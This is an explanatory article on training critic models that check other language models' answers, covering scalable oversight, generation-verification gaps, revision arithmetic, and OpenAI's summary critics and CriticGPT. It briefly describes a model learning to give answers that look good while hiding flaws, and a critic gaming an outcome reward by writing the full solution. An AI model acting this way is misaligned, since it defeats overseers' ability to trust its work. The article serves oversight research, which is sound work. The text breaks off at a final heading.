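# Training critic models, and how critique ability scales relative to generation

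## What a critic model does and how its work is scored

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and a proposed answer and writes a critique, which explains what is wrong with the answer and often suggests how to fix it. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator, or in some papers the actor or the task model. Researchers train critics to imitate critiques that people wrote, or reward them when a critique leads to a successful fix or when their verdict on the answer is correct. How far people can rely on critics to supervise more capable generators depends partly on whether the ability to criticise grows faster or slower than the ability to answer.

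### The loop

In the basic arrangement, a person or a dataset supplies a question, the generator answers it, and the critic reads both and writes a critique. The generator then reads all three texts and writes a revised answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from summarisation. The task was to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The proposed summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting is a video game, which the story's closing words identify as Minecraft. The revised summary placed the kingdom in Minecraft and changed little else.

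The loop can run several times. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for code that writes its critiques in a fixed format, with an analysis of the solution's strengths and weaknesses, suggestions for improvement, and a final judgement of "correct" or "incorrect". The loop stops when the critic judges the solution "correct". One model can act as both critic and generator under different prompts, but Xie and colleagues trained the critic separately and left the generator unchanged so that they could later use the same critic with a different generator.

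### Why people want critics

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their outputs, and this training is only as good as the judgements. Checking a long program or a page of factual claims takes time and expertise. If evaluators don't check carefully enough, Saunders and colleagues warn, a model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain the kinds of flaws people overlook. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising work that people struggle to evaluate.

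Critics are attractive here because a specific flaw is often easier to check than a whole answer. A reader has to compare all of a summary with the story to approve it, but needs only the story's last line to confirm that the summary missed the video game. This advantage is lost when a critique finds nothing wrong, because the reader has nothing specific to check, and a critic that raises many false alarms wastes the reader's time. On some tasks, checking is no easier than answering. One measure of the difference between the two is the generation-verification gap, which is the gain in answer quality from using a verifier's verdicts to filter a generator's answers.

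### Reward models, verifiers and the other "critic"

Other tools also evaluate answers, and their names overlap. A scalar reward model, which developers usually train on human preferences, rates an answer's quality with a single number. That number can be used to rank two answers, but it doesn't show the generator what to change. A verifier outputs a verdict or a score, with or without written reasoning. Verifiers and critic models are hard to separate, because a critique that ends in "incorrect" contains a verdict, and researchers can use that verdict alone. However, a person who receives only the verdict has to find the error without help.

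The word "critic" is most confusing in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it produces. There, the word has an older meaning, a component that estimates future reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to language models by treating the language model as the "actor", while the "critic" is often a value head, an extra output on the same model that predicts the reward to expect from the text so far. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the critic's purpose as credit assignment. When a long solution ends in a wrong answer, a single reward at the end does not show which step went wrong, but running estimates of the expected reward help to find the mistake.

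A value estimate is a number assigned to an unfinished answer, and it depends on which generator will finish it. A half-written proof has a higher value if a stronger generator will continue it, whereas the remark "line three drops a minus sign" is true whichever generator continues. Shan and colleagues make the distinction slightly less clear by having their value-estimating critic reason in words first, but the training still uses the number. Papers on critique-writing models sometimes call the generator the actor, which makes the two kinds of critic easier to confuse.

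### Judging and advising

Writing a useful critique takes two skills. Discrimination is judging whether an answer is correct, without having to say why. Helpfulness is how much the critique helps a person find a flaw or a generator fix one. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this division and calls the first skill discriminability.

To measure how helpful a critique is, Saunders and colleagues asked people whether it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. Xi and colleagues and Xie and colleagues instead check whether the generator's revision is correct. A critique can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, since it may be true and clear but call for a repair that the generator cannot make. Because of this mismatch, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic for one particular generator and updates the critic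 as that generator improves.

A critic could have one skill without the other. One critic might flag every wrong answer but add only "check your reasoning". Another might give excellent repair advice on wrong answers but equally confident advice on right ones, leading the generator to ruin them. The first critic's shortfall is called the discriminator-critique gap, the amount by which a model's ability to tell that an answer is flawed exceeds its ability to state the flaw. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a study of web-page generation, found that rewarding either skill alone did worse than rewarding both, and concluded that the skills need separate attention in training.

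An answer key can hide a critic's failure to discriminate between right and wrong answers. The key can be any outside check of correctness, such as a reference answer or a set of unit tests, and papers often call it an oracle. If the key is used to send only wrong answers to revision, the critic doesn't have to judge whether an answer is right, and it can't spoil a right one. Xi and colleagues ran such a test deliberately, to measure helpfulness by itself, but scores from this set-up overestimate how well a critic will perform when no key is available.

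### Four scores

Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. Every answer then goes through one round of critique and revision. The revisions correct 12 of the 60 wrong answers and make 3 of the 40 right ones wrong, leaving 40 + 12 − 3 = 49 right answers. Suppose also that the critic marked 34 of the 40 right answers "correct" and 42 of the 60 wrong answers "incorrect".

| Score | How to compute it | In the example |
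|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after revision | right revised answers ÷ all answers | 49 ÷ 100 = 49% |
| Share of wrong answers mended | wrong answers that became right ÷ wrong first answers | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |
| Share of right answers spoiled | right answers that became wrong ÷ right first answers | 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5% |
| Verdict accuracy | verdicts that match the answer key ÷ all verdicts on first answers | 76 ÷ 100 = 76% |

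The first three scores are related. If a is the generator's accuracy before revision, m the share of wrong answers mended and s the share of right answers spoiled, then accuracy after revision is a + m(1 − a) − sa. With the example's rates, the critic raises the accuracy of a generator that is right 40% of the time by nine points. With the same rates and a generator that is right 90% of the time, the critic mends 2 answers in 100 and spoils 6.75, which lowers accuracy to 85.25%. The critic breaks even at a = m ÷ (m + s), here about 73%. Real rates would not stay fixed as the generator changed, but the arithmetic shows why spoiling matters more as generators improve, since there are fewer wrong answers to mend and more right ones to spoil.

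Published change rates depend on which denominator is used. As shares of all 100 questions in the example, the critic corrects 12% and turns 3% from right to wrong, a gain of 9 percentage points. Xie and colleagues describe their two change rates as fractions of the initially wrong and initially right solutions, but the entries in their tables add up only as shares of all problems (7.88 initially right + 4.73 corrected − 0.85 made wrong = 11.76). *ReCrit* (2026) similarly compares corrections with harmful switches, and it also reports accuracy before the critique. Without that starting accuracy, a model whose first answers had improved could be mistaken for one that uses criticism better.

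Whichever denominator is used, accuracy after revision can rise without useful criticism. According to *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), on self-contained tasks that a model can solve in one pass, a critic rewarded for final outcomes during training can learn to write out the complete solution for the generator to copy, which raises the score with very little criticism. A generator may also correct itself just because it gets a second try, so Saunders and colleagues compare revisions that follow a critique with "direct refinements", in which the model revises its answer without one.

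Verdict accuracy is misleading when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a critic that always outputs "correct" scores 90% without catching any errors. Xi and colleagues report what looks like a real case. One of their generators was right on 84.6% of a mathematics test and 21.6% of a broader, harder test. Three comparison critics had verdict accuracies of 83% to 85% on the first test and 21% to 24% on the second, about what a critic would score by approving nearly every answer.

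Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend fixing this by computing accuracy separately for each class and taking the mean. The critic that always approves gets 100% on right answers and 0% on wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The critic in the table gets 85% and 70%, for a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. Collot and colleagues also show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking, using two judges compared on 1,000 model responses, of which 8.3% broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable responses, while Judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. Judge B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. A judge that flagged nothing would have scored 91.7% on plain accuracy, higher than either.

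Many papers report F1 instead, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserved the flag) with recall (the share of deserving items that were flagged). F1 also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If a flag means "correct", the critic that always approves would score about 95% on the generator that is right 90% of the time. Xie and colleagues report F1 separately for each class, which reveals the problem because the same critic scores zero on the wrong answers.

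### The training methods in brief

Most of the training experiments build on a few standard techniques. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the critic by imitation. Developers collect examples of a question, an answer and a good critique, then adjust the critic to assign a higher probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of that critique. A person or another model has to write the examples.

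Policy-gradient reinforcement learning trains a critic without example critiques to copy. The critic writes a critique, a rule scores it, and training makes high-scoring critiques more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The critic receives a refinement reward when the revised answer is correct, and a discrimination reward when its verdict on the original answer is correct. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning on examples updates the model token by token, while reinforcement learning from human feedback works on whole responses and can also teach the model what to avoid.

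A reward is usually a proxy for what the developers want, and a model trained hard enough on it will learn to score highly without doing the job well. Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point. The drift is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how differently two models spread their probabilities over the same text. Training then maximises the reward minus β times that divergence, where the developers choose β. A larger β keeps the critic closer to the starting model, which limits both how much it can learn and how far it can exploit the reward.

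A reward also means little without something to compare it with, since on an easy problem almost any critique leads to a correct revision. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, gets this comparison from a value network, which reinforcement learning calls the "critic". That network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to avoid it. GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and credits each with its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The related REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other samples and skips the division.

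For a critic model, the group is a set of critiques of one answer. If the critic writes four critiques of a wrong solution and only the first leads to a correct revision, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The first critique gets a credit of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four revisions had succeeded or all four had failed, every credit would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the problem. Xie and colleagues consider this a benefit because it concentrates training on problems where a better critique changes the result.

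## Theoretical arguments about checking and producing answers

Training a critic is useful only if it can find faults that the generator failed to avoid. People usually expect that it can, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Wei gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but very little effort to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but testing whether the site works is quick. Jan Leike applies the same idea to critics in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, since a person can confirm a bug that a model has pointed out much more easily than they could find it themselves.

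### The analogy with P and NP

Computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, makes this idea precise. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. If the problem is whether a large sudoku has a solution, a correctly filled grid is a certificate. The class co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" has a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem in polynomial time doesn't need a certificate to check the answer. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

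Saunders and colleagues use these classes to compare ways of supervising a model. They treat a person as a machine limited to polynomial time and the model as a machine with unlimited computing power. If people train the model by demonstrating answers, they have to solve each problem themselves, so the method covers only P. If people judge the model's answers instead, the method covers NP and co-NP, since they only have to check what the model finds.

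A critic extends this by one level. The typical problem at the next level is to decide whether there is an answer y that no possible critique c can refute. No person could read every possible critique, but if a critic can find a valid critique whenever one exists, the person can read that critic's best attempt and accept the answer if the attempt fails. At the level after that, another model criticises the critiques and the person judges only its objections. Debate, a proposal in which models argue in front of a human judge, adds a level with each turn.

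The analogy is less favourable to having people repeatedly edit the model's answers. Saunders and colleagues see no clear way for this method to go beyond P, because people still have to write the improvements.

### Where the analogy fails

NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy to NP leaves out cases where checking is hard. In those cases, producing an answer can be easier than checking one. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

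One reply is that a supervisor doesn't have to accept every program. She can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt, or ask for a proof that it does. This works when the generator can make the desired property obvious with reasonable effort. It works less well for a claim such as "this code has no security holes", which covers every input and every method of attack. Finding a single hole proves the code is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that it is safe. To approve the code, a reviewer has to settle hard questions such as whether each component is safe and whether the assumptions behind a formal proof hold in practice.

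Critics help with this problem only if people can confirm the flaws that critics report. Much of the disagreement about relying on critics is over how often a serious flaw stays hard to confirm after someone points it out. If such flaws are rare, a strong critic's failure to find a convincing flaw is good evidence for the answer. If they are common, people will dismiss some true reports as false alarms. In software, a successful attack can confirm a reported security hole, but a flaw in a long-term plan may have no such test.

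Complexity classes also describe how difficulty grows for the best possible algorithm, which may have little to do with what a particular trained model can do. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that only the largest models they tested gained from checking their own answers to small sudokus, although the rules for checking are simple. They found almost no gain on trivia questions, and suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or has little to check its answer against. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that a gap between checking and producing facts may still exist despite the trivia result, and that gaps on different kinds of task need not share a mechanism.

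Even within one model, learning to check answers doesn't require learning to produce them. An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that such a model can learn to verify answers while its probability of producing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor. For example, suppose training raises a model's chance of writing a correct proof from one in a million to one in 100,000, and leaves the probabilities of wrong proofs almost unchanged. The correct proof now scores higher than any wrong one, so the model can tell them apart, but it will still almost never write the correct one.

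### Better critics and subtler errors

The current gap between checking and producing answers doesn't determine how that gap will change as models improve. Saunders and colleagues describe two opposing trends. Larger models are better at recognising flaws, but the flaws that remain in their answers may be harder to recognise. They also consider it unclear whether producing or criticising should be the stronger ability. For example, a person may know how to smile for a photograph without being able to explain why another smile looks false, and can also criticise a bad plot without being able to write a good story.

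Whether criticism appears to be falling behind generation can depend on how it is measured. Suppose that a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers and catches 15 of them, while its successor makes 5 errors, all subtle, and catches 3. The share of errors caught falls from 75% to 60%, which suggests that criticism is falling behind. But the number of uncaught errors also falls, from 5 to 2, and the successor might have caught 19 of the original 20 errors.

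### The absolute and relative gaps

Song and colleagues measure checking by how much filtering raises the average quality of the answers that remain. In their definition, a generator f produces an answer y to a prompt x, which is drawn from a task's prompt distribution μ. The utility u(x, y) is the answer's true quality, which for a mathematics problem is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. J(f) is the average utility over prompts from μ and answers from f.

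A verifier g assigns each answer a score û(x, y), and a weight function w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. In the simplest case, w is 1 for scores at or above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so low-scoring answers drop out. Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one, produces a filtered generator, written here as f_g. The generation-verification gap, or absolute gap, is then

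gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

If f and g are the same model, the gap is what the model gains by checking its own answers. For a single prompt, the gap equals the covariance between weight and utility, divided by the average weight. It is therefore positive only if the generator's answers vary in quality and the verifier tends to give the better ones more weight.

Song and colleagues point out that a generator with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, and that its few errors are likely to be subtle. They therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement:

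relative gap(f, g) = average over x of [J_x(f_g) − J_x(f)] ÷ [U_max − J_x(f)]

Here J_x is the average utility on prompt x, and U_max is the highest possible utility, which is 1 when answers are either right or wrong.

If two models each filter their own answers to the same prompt, filtering might raise one model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and the other's from 90% to 93%. The absolute gap would be 10 points for the first model and 3 for the second. The relative gap, which divides the absolute gap by the error rate before filtering, would be 10 ÷ 50 = 20% for the first and 3 ÷ 10 = 30% for the second.

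With several prompts, the result depends on whether the division or the averaging comes first. If the two pairs of numbers were one model's results on two prompts, its relative gap would be 25%, the average of 20% and 30%. Dividing the average gain of 6.5 points by the average room for improvement of 30 points would give 21.7% instead.

Both gaps depend on the generator's starting accuracy as well as the verifier's skill. If a filter keeps a share r of the right answers and a share q of the wrong ones, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by r ÷ q. Moving from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 1 to 1.5. Moving from 90% to 93% multiplies them by 1.48, from 9 to about 13.3. The two models in the example are therefore almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, although one gap falls sharply between them and the other rises. The table applies this arithmetic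 to a filter that always multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 points | 4.8% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 20.0% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points | 31.0% |

The absolute gap is largest for the middling generator, because a weak generator has few right answers to keep and a strong one has few wrong answers to remove. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which the gains from a fixed verifier, GPT-4o, are largest for weak-to-medium generators. If a strong generator's errors are also subtler, its wrong answers could be more likely to pass the filter, which would reduce the gains further.

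### What "grows faster" can mean

Whether critique ability grows faster or slower than generation depends on the measure used and on which model is changing. People use the same description for at least five different questions.

| Question | Critic or verifier | Generator | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do larger models write better critiques? | grows | stays fixed | helpfulness of critiques on the same answers |
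| Does a model get better at criticising its own answers? | grows | the same model | helpfulness of critiques on its own flawed answers |
| Does a model gain more accuracy by checking itself? | grows | the same model | absolute gap |
| Does checking remove a larger share of its shortfall? | grows | the same model | relative gap |
| Does an existing critic remain useful for stronger generators? | stays fixed | grows | change in accuracy after filtering or revision |

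The answers can differ without contradicting one another. A larger critic may write better critiques of a fixed set of answers but find a smaller share of the flaws in its own, more polished answers. A fixed critic may help less as the generator gets stronger, even if new critics are improving quickly. Saunders and colleagues' discriminator-critique gap is a separate comparison, between a model's ability to recognise a flaw and its ability to state it.

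### A model of repeated revision

The generation-verification gap covers filtering, which doesn't change the answers themselves. Xie and colleagues model revision as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. In the model, each answer is either right or wrong, and every round of revision corrects the same share m of wrong answers and spoils the same share s of right ones. Each round therefore changes accuracy from a to a + m(1 − a) − sa.

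Xie and colleagues assume a starting accuracy of 10% and choose rates for two hypothetical critics. The weak critic keeps 70% of the right answers and corrects 15% of the wrong ones, while the strong critic keeps 90% and corrects 30%. After one round, accuracy is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 20.5% with the weak critic and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 36% with the strong one. All the figures in their table are calculated from these assumed rates.

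| Rounds | Weak critic | Strong critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 51.6% |
| 5 | 32.2% | 69.9% |
| Long-run limit | 33.3% | 75.0% |

Accuracy stops changing when each round spoils as many answers as it mends, or sa = m(1 − a). Solving for a gives m ÷ (m + s), which is 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = one third for the weak critic and 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = three quarters for the strong one. These are also the break-even accuracies for a single round.

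Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, solve the same equation for any number of rounds. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − s − m, and the limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. If the rates stayed the same, the weak critic would lower a generator's accuracy from 90% to 64.5% in one round and eventually to one third. If revision never spoiled a right answer, as when an answer key is used to stop revision once the answer is right, any positive mending rate would eventually bring accuracy to 100%.

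Xie and colleagues' simulation also adds a classifier that chooses among all the attempts. Their stronger classifier accepts 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Without critiques, each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, so a random choice among the accepted answers would be right only 28% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. The weaker classifier accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but with the strong critic, the accuracy of the attempts approaches 75%, and a random choice among the accepted answers would approach 86%. This explains their finding that good critiques can make up for weak discrimination. The calculation assumes that the classifier rejects wrong answers as often after revision as before, which may be optimistic if revision removes the obvious errors first.

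### Testing the constant mending rate

The long-run limits hold only if s and m stay the same from round to round, which can be tested with Xie and colleagues' measurements. They paired their trained critic with a fixed generator on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Accuracy was 7.88% at the start, 11.76% after one round, 14.18% after two, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five. In the first round, revision mended 5.1% of the wrong solutions and spoiled 10.8% of the right ones. If those rates had continued, accuracy would have reached 15.0% after two rounds, 17.8% after three and 22.0% after five, with a long-run limit of about 32%. The prediction is close for the second round but almost six points too high by the fifth.

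Most of the shortfall seems to come from failures to correct wrong solutions. The share of problems whose solution started right and ended wrong was 0.85% after both one round and five. The share that had gone from wrong to right grew by 4.73 points in the first round, 2.54 in the second and 0.85 in the third. Some corrected solutions may have become wrong again, which these totals don't show separately.

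One would expect the rate to fall if some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose that 20 of 100 wrong answers have a 50% chance of repair in each round and the other 80 have none. On average, the first round fixes 10 of the 100 (10%), the second fixes 5 of the remaining 90 (5.6%), and the third fixes 2.5 of the remaining 85 (2.9%). The rate falls because the remaining errors are harder, even though the critic is no worse. Xie and colleagues' stopping rule could also contribute, because a wrong solution that the critic approves is not revised again.

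Yang and colleagues found much steadier rates. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the keeping and mending rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds. Predictions from a single round also closely matched the results of five rounds across eight models and eight datasets. However, the researchers prompted revisions only by asking the question again, without a separate critic, and they leave external feedback and further tests on multi-step reasoning to future work. Xie and colleagues' results are closer to the case of a trained critic, and in those results a first-round forecast would have been too optimistic.

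## Critics trained on human labels and tested with human reviewers

The forecasts of repeated revision depend on knowing which answers are right, but many tasks have no answer key, so a person has to decide whether a critique is correct. Two OpenAI projects, published in 2022 and 2024, trained critics on these judgments and tested whether the critics helped people find more flaws. The models are long out of date, but both projects planted known flaws in answers and counted how many the reviewers found, which is hard to do with critics in daily use.

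### How OpenAI trained its 2022 critics

Saunders and colleagues worked mainly on topic-based summarisation, in which the writer summarises one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles.

The researchers had to collect the rest of the data in rounds, because most of the tasks required a model's output. After the first round, they trained a model to write summaries. In the second round, the contractors rated that model's summaries, criticised them and often rewrote them. Each critique had to name one specific flaw and give its severity, from "minor" to "critical". A contractor who gave a summary less than full marks had to write at least one critique, and a summary with no critique counted as flawless. In the third round, the contractors read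 between 8 and 16 model-written critiques of each summary and marked the helpful ones.

| Task | What the model learned to produce | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | a summary | 6,235 |
| Judging an answer | whether the summary has a flaw | 31,279 |
| Criticising | a critique of the summary | 15,277 |
| Judging a critique | whether the critique is helpful | 41,724 |
| Refining | a better summary | 14,323 |

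The researchers fine-tuned a single model on all five tasks, along with some older question-answering and summarisation data. They hid the critique in half of the refinement examples so that the model also learned to revise without one. Joint training exposed the generator and critic to the same data, so the researchers could rule out a difference in training as the reason when the critic missed a flaw.

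For each summary, the model first output "yes" or "no" to indicate whether there was anything to criticise, and wrote a critique after a "yes". The researchers used the probability of "yes" to score the summary, and a similar question about each critique to score its helpfulness. They could also fill in the "yes" themselves, which forced the model to criticise even a perfect summary.

Contractors found the trained model's critiques helpful more often than those of a general instruction-following model built from the same pre-trained model. They found critiques written by people more helpful than either model's.

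### The assistance experiment

To test whether the critiques helped reviewers, Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. The summary came from the model, a person doing an honest job, or a person who had deliberately hidden a flaw in it. Half of the contractors saw critiques and half worked without them, which made six conditions. Six contractors handled each question, one per condition, and none had seen the passage before.

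Reviewers with help saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, ranked by helpfulness score. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there. The passages were longer than those in the training data because the researchers wanted a task on which help would make a visible difference.

Reviewers with help found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone. They also gave those summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor flaws or omissions, but reviewers with help also reported more major and critical flaws.

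Most of the flaws on the assisted lists came from the model, and reviewers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. They copied about as many critiques as unassisted reviewers wrote. If the total rose by half, assisted reviewers must have written only about half as many critiques of their own as unassisted reviewers did. The model's list therefore seems to have replaced part of their search as well as adding to it.

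Reviewers may have accepted false critiques, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily better. The summaries with hidden flaws give a more reliable test because their writers had recorded the flaws. The writers later checked whether each reviewer had found them and whether the reviewer's other critiques were valid.

| Result on summaries with a hidden flaw | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
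| Reviewers who found the hidden flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The margins are one standard error. The 18-percentage-point improvement on hidden flaws is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in novel critiques is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be noise. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but reviewers with help wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones must have risen, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

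The experiment shows that critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, but not that a critic can help people with work beyond their own ability. Reviewers needed at most about ten minutes per summary, and could probably have confirmed most of the flaws by reading the passage carefully. The critic also learned from the same pool of contractors that supplied the reviewers, and a model that only imitates contractors is unlikely to raise a flaw that none of them would have raised. Saunders and colleagues describe the effect of the critiques as making those contractors more careful.

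There was also no objective standard for a good summary. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time. An earlier version of the experiment asked people to choose the better answer, which is closer to the judgements used in training, and treated the view of five unassisted people as correct. In that version, critiques written by people significantly improved a single reviewer's accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

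### CriticGPT

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, quoted the suspect parts of the code and commented on each.

Contractors made most of the training data by inserting subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then describing each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were told to use only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

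The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code without knowing where each came from. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem, and how good it was overall.

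The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall rankings and used PPO to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Unlike later methods that reward a critique when the fix works, this one doesn't need an answer key, but it does need people to rank critiques well. Planted bugs made that easier. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had only ordinary flawed code, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without any planted bugs did much worse, although GPT-4 judged them instead of people.

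The final step was a search over possible critiques. The researchers forced the critic to begin quoting a piece of code, sampled four continuations and kept the two that the reward model scored highest. They then forced the critic to add another quotation to each of the two and repeated the process, which produced 28 critiques after four rounds. They selected the critique with the highest sum of its reward-model score and a bonus for each quoted passage, so a larger bonus favoured longer critiques.

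### How CriticGPT compared with human reviewers

McAleese and colleagues compared the critic with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example.

On code with planted bugs, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. ChatGPT, which was prompted but not specially trained as a critic, also caught many more than the contractors. The researchers attribute the contractors' results mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to their gaps in knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could probably outperform the models.

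CriticGPT's lead over the contractors was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a person had already caught, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time. These bugs were easier for people to find, since someone already had, and they differed from most of the critic's training data. Before the researchers added the search step, CriticGPT was in some cases less thorough than ChatGPT on these bugs. It had learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

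People also wrote critiques with far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than ChatGPT or CriticGPT did. CriticGPT produced fewer of both than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call its absolute rate "quite high". In one of their published samples, a review of a short encryption program, at least one of the critic's comments describes a problem that doesn't exist.

Critiques that caught more bugs also tended to include more invented ones. A critique that makes ten claims is more likely to include the real bug than one that makes two, but it is also more likely to include a false claim. The search bonus let the researchers choose a balance between the two without retraining the critic. They didn't know which balance would be best for collecting training data, because testing each setting would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

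For a given level of thoroughness, teams of a human contractor and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. The contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of contractors working alone.

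It isn't clear that raters preferred critiques from teams of a contractor and CriticGPT to those from CriticGPT alone. They chose the team's critique over the unassisted contractor's 60.4% of the time, close to the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. The person in the team mainly helped by filtering out false claims.

The critic also found problems in work that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, which led to a substantially lower rating in 24% of these cases. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The difference measures more than the critic's assistance, because the critic had selected the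 answers in the first group and its critiques could also have swayed reviewers toward lower ratings.

A second measurement bears on the discriminator-critique gap. McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critics therefore described many bugs that the classifier had missed, although one might expect a model to recognise at least as many flaws as it can describe. The classifier may have been a poor test of what the critic could recognise, and the researchers left the question open.

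Their least favourable result came from difficult competition problems, where unit tests determined which solutions were correct. Contractors saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running any code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many answers from the generator to find passing solutions to problems this hard, but the critic got only one attempt at each solution. The critic was also an early version without the search step, so the result reflects the limits of a single critique without search more than the limits of the method.

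Neither OpenAI project trained a new generator on judgements that people had made with a critic's help, so the experiments don't test the last step in the argument for critics, that such judgements produce better models. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own into the training data.

### Critics in deployed code review

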